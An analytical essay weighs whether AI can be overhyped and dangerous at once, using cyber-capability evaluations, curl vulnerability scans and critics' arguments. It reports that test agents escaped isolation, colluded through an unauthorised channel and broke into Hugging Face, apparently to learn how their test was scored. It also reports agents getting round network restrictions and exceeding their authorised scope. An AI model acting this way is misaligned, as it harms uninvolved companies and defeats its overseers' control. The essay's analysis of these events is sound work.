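The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests new models and doesn't sell any, though it depends on companies for early access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, describes an attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

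AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement over the earlier version could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). But the newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so luck is a less likely explanation for the two results together. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic was soon not the only company whose model could do it.

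These networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model began with access to them. The model also wasn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms, whereas a failed attempt on a real company might alert the security staff, who could then block the next one. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

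Willison thinks AISI's results back up Anthropic's claims about identifying vulnerabilities, but they support only part of those claims. Anthropic also said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in real software, which tests on a simulated network can't confirm.

### Marcus's replies

In April, Marcus published his main reply to the hacking claims, *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He objected that the model had faced software with "sandboxing" turned off. Sandboxing confines a program, such as a web page's code, so that it can't reach the rest of the computer. He added that open-weight models, which anyone can download, can already do a fair amount of what Mythos does in a simplified set-up, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. He felt that "we were played", but he also saw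 the demonstration as proof that better regulation and technical preparation were needed.

The newer tests that Epoch AI collected only partly address the first objection. In ExploitBench, models attack real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, with the standard protections switched on. Mythos Preview made a big jump on this test, but a model earns full marks for running its own code inside the browser's sandbox, without having to escape it.

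The second objection relies on a similar simplification. The security start-up AISLE found that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw in a passage that someone has picked out is much easier than finding it in a large program. AISLE also benefits if customers believe that good security software matters more than access to the most advanced model.

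In May, Marcus turned to METR's chart of time horizons, on which Mythos Preview had scored very highly. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argued that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the chart covers only software tasks, and that much of the recent improvement probably comes from tools such as code interpreters. He predicted that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how many online jobs an AI can do.

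This is a good reply to anyone who expects Mythos to replace most workers, but it has little bearing on whether Mythos is dangerous when used for hacking. A criminal doesn't care whether the hacking ability comes from the model or its tools, and may not need the model to be good at other jobs.

Marcus also noted that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many kinds of test. Epoch AI later built a version of the index for cybersecurity alone, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Both findings can be true, because a model can be close to the trend overall and ahead of it in cybersecurity.

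Epoch AI also found that some people had thought Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 because they had seen results from an early version of the model, or from older tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch's own index still relies partly on results reported by Anthropic, since much of the jump comes from four sets of tests, one of which Anthropic created and ran itself.

Anthropic reported that Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity test, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport considered this gain steady progress rather than a "nightmarish leap". It would also be correct to say that the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

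### The single flaw in curl

The evidence that Mythos Preview was a big advance is weaker for finding new flaws than for exploiting known ones. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 major organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. But the organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget.

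The best-known disappointment was Mythos's scan of curl, a free data-transfer program that billions of devices use. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, never received the access he was promised, so someone else ran the scan and sent him the findings. They contained one real, low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) called Anthropic's launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" and said he saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than earlier tools.

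OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that experts disagreed over whether the scan's single finding showed a weak model or unusually secure code. Later discoveries count against the second explanation. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) explained that in October the project was preparing to fix 22 more vulnerabilities in a single release, which it brought forward because one was "rather significant". By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Unless most of these were introduced in code added after the scan, the scan missed many.

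That still doesn't show that AI is bad at finding flaws. Stenberg says many people now have capable models and tools, so some of the people who later found flaws probably used AI. A single scan is also a weak test of a model whose results improve with more computation.

In November a second Anthropic service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, of which the project confirmed five, according to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The developers classed another 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the remaining four. Anthropic's tool had therefore found 41 real problems, but most did not meet curl's standard for a vulnerability, which the project had recently raised. Anthropic could report 45 security flaws and a sceptic could report a failure rate of 89% without disagreeing about the code itself.

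The dispute over Mythos Preview thus contains several kinds of difference:

| Point of dispute | Kind of difference | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it much better at exploiting known flaws? | Evidence | Newer, harder tests, which have largely done so |
| Does it find more flaws than older models for the same money? | Evidence that nobody has published | Giving old and new models the same code and budget |
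| Is seven months ahead of trend a "leap"? | Standard | Stating the size of the gain and dropping the word |
| Could it break into well-defended companies? | Inference | Tests with active defenders, which AISI is preparing |
| Should a private company decide who gets such a model first? | Mostly values | Perhaps only a compromise |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company that had not agreed to a test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that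 about 700 had joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

The incident is hard to explain as marketing, because the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had identified its agents as the source. OpenAI also had little to gain from the publicity, since companies that let agents use their computers want agents that stay within their limits. The evidence about what the agents did is less independent, because METR presumably had to rely on OpenAI's records.

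Sceptics can accept all of this and still blame the companies' poor security. LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes fits the case well. It also fits Anthropic's admission, reported by Anadolu Agency in July, that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

The agents reached the outside world through an unsecured opening, but they needed some skill to then break into another company's systems. AISI had tested agents on undefended networks, which left open whether they could break into defended ones. The break-in at Hugging Face, a working business, is partial evidence that they can, though it doesn't show that they could break into a bank. Hugging Face also detected the attack within days, and few criminals could afford to run hundreds of OpenAI's agents at once.

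Poor security and capable agents were therefore both causes of the break-in, and much of the argument over which to blame is about what people mean by "dangerous AI". Some people mean the model alone, so they stress its skill. Others mean the model as companies run it, including the sandbox, so by their definition bad security makes AI more dangerous.

### Pauses and a shelved release

Bender and Hanna judge people's sincerity by their conduct. After the summer's incidents, AI companies did several things that cost them time or money:

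- OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* says that it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.
- In September an OpenAI agent got round network restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models.
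- Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

An act is good evidence of sincerity if a company that didn't believe its own warnings would be unlikely to do it. The August pause is fairly weak evidence. It was short, and GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, only six days after the largest run resumed. Even an insincere company could accept that delay for the sake of its reputation.

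The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against the marketing theory. A company earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell, and the delay gives rivals time to catch up. The theory predicts that a company will talk about danger while selling the product, as Altman accused Anthropic of doing, but it doesn't explain as easily why a company would cancel the sale.

OpenAI may have had other motives, such as fear of lawsuits, new regulation or another embarrassing break-in. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product, and a company might hold it back for the same reason that a carmaker delays a car with bad brakes. The pauses and the shelved release are therefore good evidence that OpenAI had trouble controlling its agents and took the problem seriously, but very weak evidence about extinction, because a company that thought extinction impossible would have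 had much the same reasons to act.

Bender and Hanna could also reply that anyone who saw a real chance of killing everyone would stop for longer than a few weeks. The usual defence is that a company that stops alone only lets a less careful rival take the lead. That may be true, but it is also a convenient belief for a company that wants to continue. A more revealing test would be whether OpenAI or Anthropic withholds a finished model after a competitor starts selling an equally capable one.

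## Whether one person can coherently hold both views

Marcus called the launch of Mythos Preview overblown and asked for better regulation of AI in the same post. Whether he contradicted himself depends on what AI is being compared with when it is called "overhyped" and when it is called "dangerous", though he will seem to have done so to anyone who takes the two words as opposites.

### A claim and a threshold

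"Overhyped" compares what a system can do with what people claim for it, while "dangerous" compares it with what harm requires. Let C be a system's actual capability at some task, K the capability that someone claims for it, and H the least capability that would let it cause serious harm or help someone cause it. The system is overhyped if C < K and dangerously capable if C ≥ H. Both are true when:

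H ≤ C < K

Suppose a company claims that its model can break into any computer network, but tests show that it can break into small, poorly defended networks and not into a bank's. The model is overhyped, but it is also dangerous if a criminal could do serious harm by breaking into a small hospital's network.

| | Too little capability for serious harm (C < H) | Enough capability for serious harm (C ≥ H) |
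|---|---|---|
| Less capable than claimed (C < K) | Overhyped only | Overhyped and dangerous |
| As capable as claimed, or more (C ≥ K) | Neither | Dangerous only |

Which of these combinations are possible depends on how bold the claim is. If the claimed ability would be enough to do serious harm, a system either falls short of it and is overhyped or matches it and is dangerous, so nobody can consistently deny both. For example, when a company announces that its model can take over well-defended networks, a critic who says the model is harmless must also say the company is exaggerating. If the claim is modest enough that a system could fulfil it and still be harmless, the system can't be both overhyped and dangerously capable at that task. A chatbot that writes worse emails than its maker promised is overhyped, but its email writing isn't dangerously capable.

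Holding both views is therefore easier when the claims about AI are extravagant. A critic who compares AI with the boldest promise any executive has made can call almost any system overhyped, so it matters which claim the critic has in mind.

The harm threshold also varies, because some targets are easier and some harms require more skill. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed no superhuman intelligence but were well coordinated and very persistent. That was enough to break into one company. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which implies that they still fell short of that much higher threshold. Someone could agree that these agents are dangerous to companies and still think talk of a takeover is hype.

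The same reasoning applies to warnings. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, argues that people can think AI is much more dangerous than its critics on the left admit without finding human extinction especially plausible. On this view, the most alarming claims overstate the danger, but it is still large enough to call for action.

### Every step or any attempt

An agent that is too unreliable for bookkeeping can still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, and the difference grows with the number of bookkeeping steps. Suppose an office job has 20 steps that must all go right, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the agent's chance of completing the job is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A company that bought the agent to replace an accountant could reasonably call it overhyped.

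Suppose an attacker's agent has a 30% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, which is how often Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in its first evaluation. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The attacker's agent is slightly less likely than the company's to succeed on a single try, so the attacker's advantage comes entirely from retrying.

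A company can also try again if it can easily recognise a correct result. With a perfect automatic check, it would need an average of 2.8 attempts to get the office job done (1/0.36). Intruders usually know at once whether they have got in, whereas a company may not discover that its accounts are wrong until an audit. The contrast therefore depends on how easily each can check the result, as well as how often each can try.

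Both figures assume that each outcome is independent of the others, which is often untrue in practice, as GPT-5's repeated failures on the same tasks showed. An agent may get every step of a job right if it understands the job, and every step wrong if it doesn't. In the extreme case where the 20 steps all succeed or fail together, the chance of completing the job is 95%. Similarly, an attack that fails because the target has repaired a flaw will probably fail again. If ten attempts on the same network all succeed or fail together, the attacker's chance stays at 30%. Trying ten different networks raises the chance, but by less if they all run the same software.

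Failed attempts can also be costly. If the defenders notice one, they may lock the attacker out for good, so the attacker gets another try only if the last attempt failed (a 70% chance) and nobody noticed it. Let d be the chance that the defenders notice a failed attempt, and let r be 0.7 × (1 − d). The chance of getting in within ten attempts is then:

0.3 × (1 + r + r² + … + r⁹)

| Chance that defenders notice a failed attempt | Chance of getting in within ten attempts |
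|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

The attacker will probably fail once defenders notice more than about 43% of failed attempts (0.3/0.7). An attempt also loses money on average if each failure costs the attacker more than about 43% of what a success would bring in. A criminal who hopes to steal $100,000 should therefore give up if each failure costs more than about $43,000.

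Many cyberattacks cost far less than this, because the attacker can work from another country and pay only for computation. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon may have to buy regulated materials and risk arrest on every attempt. So the arithmetic supports worries about hacking much better than worries about chemical weapons.

Unreliability may also be temporary. If the office agent's success rate per step improved from 95% to 99%, its chance of completing the job would rise from 36% to 82%. Someone who calls AI overhyped because it makes mistakes in long jobs may have to change their mind after what looks like a small improvement.

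### Different tasks, dates and probabilities

The two views also fit together when they are about different tasks. Karpathy said that the sceptics' and the enthusiasts' observations are both true, since AI can be weak at everyday questions and strong at programming. So a person could call AI overhyped as a source of advice and dangerous as a hacker. Bold claims about AI tend to cover many tasks, but a system may need to be good at only one to cause harm. On most definitions, a system that fails at an important kind of work is not AGI, even if it is good enough at hacking to be dangerous.

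Others combine a low opinion of present AI with a fear of future AI. At a conference in December 2025, Marcus said that LLMs are useful but aren't delivering the revolution their developers promised and probably never will, though AGI could (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). These views are coherent together because they are about different systems. But someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end and also expects dangerous AGI by 2030 has to believe that a different method will succeed within a few years.

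A third combination is a disappointing median forecast with a small chance of an extremely bad outcome. An economist might give an 85% chance that AI adds little to growth over the next ten years, a 14% chance that it makes everyone much richer, and a 1% chance that it kills a tenth of humanity. A 1% chance of 800 million deaths is equivalent to 8 million deaths on average, and some of the sceptics in FRI's study called 1% a high risk. This economist thinks AI might become dangerous, which is a weaker claim than that today's systems already are.

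Some people hold a version of this view without giving numbers. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable" but says it would be unwise to dismiss the fears entirely. A person can consistently say both, as long as they don't treat an unknown risk as negligible. Numbers are harder to avoid in policy, because a government that spends almost nothing on preventing a catastrophe is acting as if the chance were very small, even if nobody has estimated it.

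### Harm from systems that fail

So far, danger has meant that a system is capable enough to do harm, but AI can also do harm because it isn't capable enough for the job people give it. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that many discussions of AI wrongly assume that the systems work.

They started from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, collected by journalists and others. From these they selected 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which the technology was supposedly AI or driven by data and its failure reportedly caused the harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

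- Some tasks are impossible. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to predict from a photograph of someone's face whether that person was a criminal. Critics replied that faces and crime have no connection that could make this work.
- Some systems have engineering faults. Idaho built a formula to set benefits for people with disabilities, but had to throw out two-thirds of the records behind it because of errors. Some people suddenly lost a large part of their support.
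- Some systems fail after release, in conditions their developers didn't prepare for. When someone asked Google's search engine what to do during a seizure, it returned a list of things *not* to do as if it were advice.
- Some sellers misrepresent what their product can do. The American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's facial recognition with its default setting, and it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should demand at least 95% confidence before accepting a match, but its own sales material had used 80% or 85%.

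One of the largest cases began in Britain, where the government suspected foreign students of paying others to take their English exams. The testing company used voice recognition to look for impostors and classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The government began to cancel visas even though it had nobody who could check the method. Experts later disagreed about the error rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%. If these are the shares of "invalid" results that were wrong, the company wrongly invalidated between about 340 and 10,000 tests.

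This kind of harm has a different logical form. Let R be the capability that a job requires. People hand the job to a system because they believe it is good enough, and the harm follows because it isn't:

C < R ≤ K

If this holds, C must be less than K, so the system is overhyped by definition. Someone can therefore worry about this danger and call the system overhyped without contradiction, since the hype is what makes the system dangerous. The publisher's description of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* dismisses fears of an AI takeover as hype and also calls existing AI products "unreliable, ineffective, unjust and dangerous". LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* similarly predicts an economic crisis because people have overestimated AI. In *Slopworld 2035*, a story on the Effective Altruism Forum, a company's AI agents are too unreliable to design buildings,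 so it secretly uses a conventional program. The residents end up with black mould, enormous cooling bills and rooms too narrow to use.

The 283 cases show that AI can do serious harm without being very capable, but Raji and colleagues deliberately selected failures, so the cases can't tell us how often this happens. The cases also predate ChatGPT, and many involved systems much simpler than an LLM.

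Raji and colleagues also use their argument against fears of losing control of AI. They say that anyone who worries that AI will work too well must assume that it works at all. This is true, but the AI only has to work at the harmful part. The agents at Hugging Face were skilled enough to break into a company but failed to stay within their limits. Capability and failure together can therefore make a system more dangerous than either would alone. In The Yale Review, Mitchell asks how people can so easily trick models into giving prohibited information when companies have trained them extensively to refuse. Safeguards can be overhyped too, and their failures do the most harm when the model is very capable.

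One can find out which danger someone has in mind by asking whether a more capable version of the system would be safer. More accurate voice recognition would have wrongly accused fewer students, while an AI that is better at hacking would be more useful to criminals. The answer affects policy. Raji and colleagues recommend using consumer protection law against products that don't work. That would have helped the students, but it does little about a product that works well for criminals.

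### When the two views contradict each other

Holding both views is incoherent when they are about the same task, date and standard. For example, nobody can consistently say that today's agents can't find flaws in real software and that they threaten banks because they find such flaws. The views are compatible if "AI" means a free chatbot in one and an unreleased agent in the other, but the speaker has to specify which is meant in each.

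Probabilities can also contradict each other. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that AI will not get far beyond its present abilities before 2035, and later gives a 50% chance that superintelligence will exist by then. These outcomes can't both happen, so their probabilities should total at most 100%, not 120%. If this person bought a ticket for each outcome that paid $100 if it happened, at prices of $70 and $50, they would spend $120 and get back at most $100. People can make this mistake without noticing if they give one estimate when discussing share prices and the other when discussing safety. Asking for all the probabilities at once should reveal it.

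A person can also reach both conclusions by accepting test results only when they are convenient. For example, someone might cite a simulated break-in as proof that AI is dangerous, then dismiss a high score on simulated office work because simulations leave out the complications of real life. AISI's simulated networks also left out some complications, since nobody was defending them. It is fair to treat the two results differently for a reason that does not depend on which conclusion they support, such as evidence that many real networks are almost as poorly defended.

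The rule for FRI's cruxes also applies to test scores. If a high score would make someone more confident that AI is dangerous, a low score has to make them less confident, or else they are counting only the evidence for one side.

### Bermúdez's defence of framing effects

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends a more radical view in *Rational Framing Effects* (2022). He argues that a person may rationally value the same thing differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that both describe the same thing. This contradicts a standard principle of decision theory, that rational preferences depend on the outcomes and not on how they are described.

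Bermúdez's example is Shakespeare's Macbeth, who can become king of Scotland by killing King Duncan. Macbeth prefers doing his duty as Duncan's subject to murdering him. He also prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty. Yet he knows that bravely taking the throne *is* murdering Duncan. Bermúdez argues that such preferences can be reasonable, because each description draws attention to real reasons that the other leaves in the background. He doesn't extend this defence to Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, where he thinks the wording triggers a response without giving anyone a new reason.

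Macbeth's position has an equivalent in AI policy. A minister might prefer stopping dangerous experiments to letting the industry carry on, but prefer letting it carry on to giving up the lead to a rival country, while knowing that the same pause would both stop the experiments and give up the lead. Mitchell describes how the choice of metaphor can bring such reasons to mind. People may want to regulate AI like a car or a medical device if they think of it as a tool, and to limit the computing power that companies use to train it if they think of it as an agent that could go rogue.

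Bermúdez's article appeared with more than two dozen commentaries, and the objections in them conflict. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, finds the case unconvincing and says Bermúdez pays too little attention to whether the two descriptions are equivalent. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, and the sentence doesn't mention the other 400. If readers interpret the two versions differently, a change in their answers doesn't show that they value the same outcome in two ways.

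Others agree that framing effects are often reasonable but explain them differently. Thibodeau, Holmes and a co-author (2022) think many of them come from the ordinary rules of conversation, because listeners learn something from a speaker's choice of words. The reports that AI agents "escaped" and that engineers "left the sandbox open" could describe the same event, but they suggest different causes, so a listener can sensibly react to them differently. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, thinks Bermúdez doesn't go far enough, since people may have good moral reasons for changing their answers even in many of the classic experiments.

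A further objection is that circumstances often limit how people can frame a decision. Bermúdez thinks people have some control over this, but most hear about a new AI model in the words of the company that sells it, or of a critic. If they have never considered another description, they can't have weighed the reasons it would bring to mind.

Macbeth's preferences are also circular, so he can't use them to decide what to do. He might give up something to exchange his duty for the throne, then give up something more to undo the exchange once somebody calls it murder. He can avoid this by considering both descriptions before he acts, but then he has to decide which reasons matter more. Similarly, considering a pause under both descriptions is a good start, but the minister must still decide whether to order it.

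Someone can call AI both overhyped and dangerous because they are judging it by two different standards, just as a man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. Their preferences don't change with the wording, and they can describe the system in the same words throughout, so they don't need Bermúdez's thesis to be coherent. The thesis would help only someone who both wants and doesn't want the same policy. It wouldn't help someone who gives the same event two probabilities under two names, because that person would lose bets as surely as the one whose probabilities added up to 120%.

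### McNamee, a Surrey specialist and Marcus

Several people have publicly stated both views, for different reasons. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, McNamee (2026), a former investor in Google and Facebook, rejects the idea that rogue technology will kill us. He thinks the real dangers are AI's errors, young people's loss of skills and, above all, a financial bubble that threatens the world economy.

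McNamee's opinions are consistent with each other. Errors do harm when people rely on a system that isn't good enough, and a bubble grows when investors believe exaggerated claims. An error-prone technology could also deprive young people of skills, because people can lose practice by relying on a bad tool as well as a good one. The dangers he describes come from hype and overuse, so they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerously capable. Existing models would be just as good at hacking if the bubble burst tomorrow. He therefore needs a separate argument for his denial that AI will kill us.

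*We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a Live Science article by someone who helped set up an AI institute at the University of Surrey, expects AI to end in disappointment. It says that today's models are impressive at writing, coding and mathematics but still lack consistent reasoning, long-term planning and reliable performance in unfamiliar situations. The writer is most worried about incomplete systems that pursue narrow objectives. This position also passes the test, because a system can be too limited to count as AGI but capable enough to do damage while pursuing a narrow goal.

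His case against a takeover is weaker. He argues that AI depends on electricity, chips and networks, so in most scenarios people could stop it by cutting off one of these. That works only if they know which system to switch off. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source of the Hugging Face attack four days after Hugging Face had made it public, and a more careful group of agents might take longer to find. The attack fits his worry about narrow objectives better than it fits his argument that people could stop a takeover.

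Marcus makes the strongest claims on both sides. He has combined scepticism with calls for caution since at least 2023, when he and Altman both urged politicians at a Senate hearing to consider regulation. According to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), his central belief is that generative AI is too flawed to be transformative. By October 2026 he wanted companies to withdraw AI agents with internet access from the market until they could fix them. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) compares these agents to a car with defective brakes and warns that every minute of delay risks disaster.

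The two claims are compatible if "transformative" refers to useful work. An agent can be too unreliable to replace an accountant and, for much the same reason, too unreliable to leave unsupervised on the internet. Marcus has long connected these two problems. In the Axios interview, he said one problem with LLMs is that nobody can really align them.

A slowdown in progress doesn't rule out danger either. In an interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus said that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns". That judgement looks doubtful after the results of 2026, such as Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. But even if it were right, a model already above the harm threshold would stay above it.

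His statements of April and October 2026 are harder to reconcile. In April he thought that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than its predecessors and that its hacking abilities had been oversold. In October he considered the current generation of agents too dangerous to sell. He may have changed his mind because of the incidents in between, or he may have thought all along that the danger lay more in agents ignoring instructions than in their skill. Either position is coherent. But an agent that ignores instructions would need no recall if it couldn't break into anything, so it would help to know whether he now rates the agents' hacking ability higher than he did in April.

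He is less consistent in how he uses evidence. When OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten mathematical problems, Marcus objected that the company hadn't said how many the model had tried. But in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, from September 2026, he cites a count of security incidents without saying how many times companies had run their agents. Thirty thousand incidents would be a rate of 3% in a million runs, but 0.003% in a billion. He does note that most of the incidents aren't known to have caused real-world harm.

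He could defend the difference by pointing out that the two numbers serve different purposes. We need a model's success rate to judge how good it is at mathematics, but a single incident can show that an agent is able to cause harm. That is a good reason for concern, and it fits the threshold analysis, but it is a weaker reason for a recall. For an ordinary product such as a car, a regulator would want to know how often the brakes fail and how serious the accidents are, and Marcus's count shows neither.
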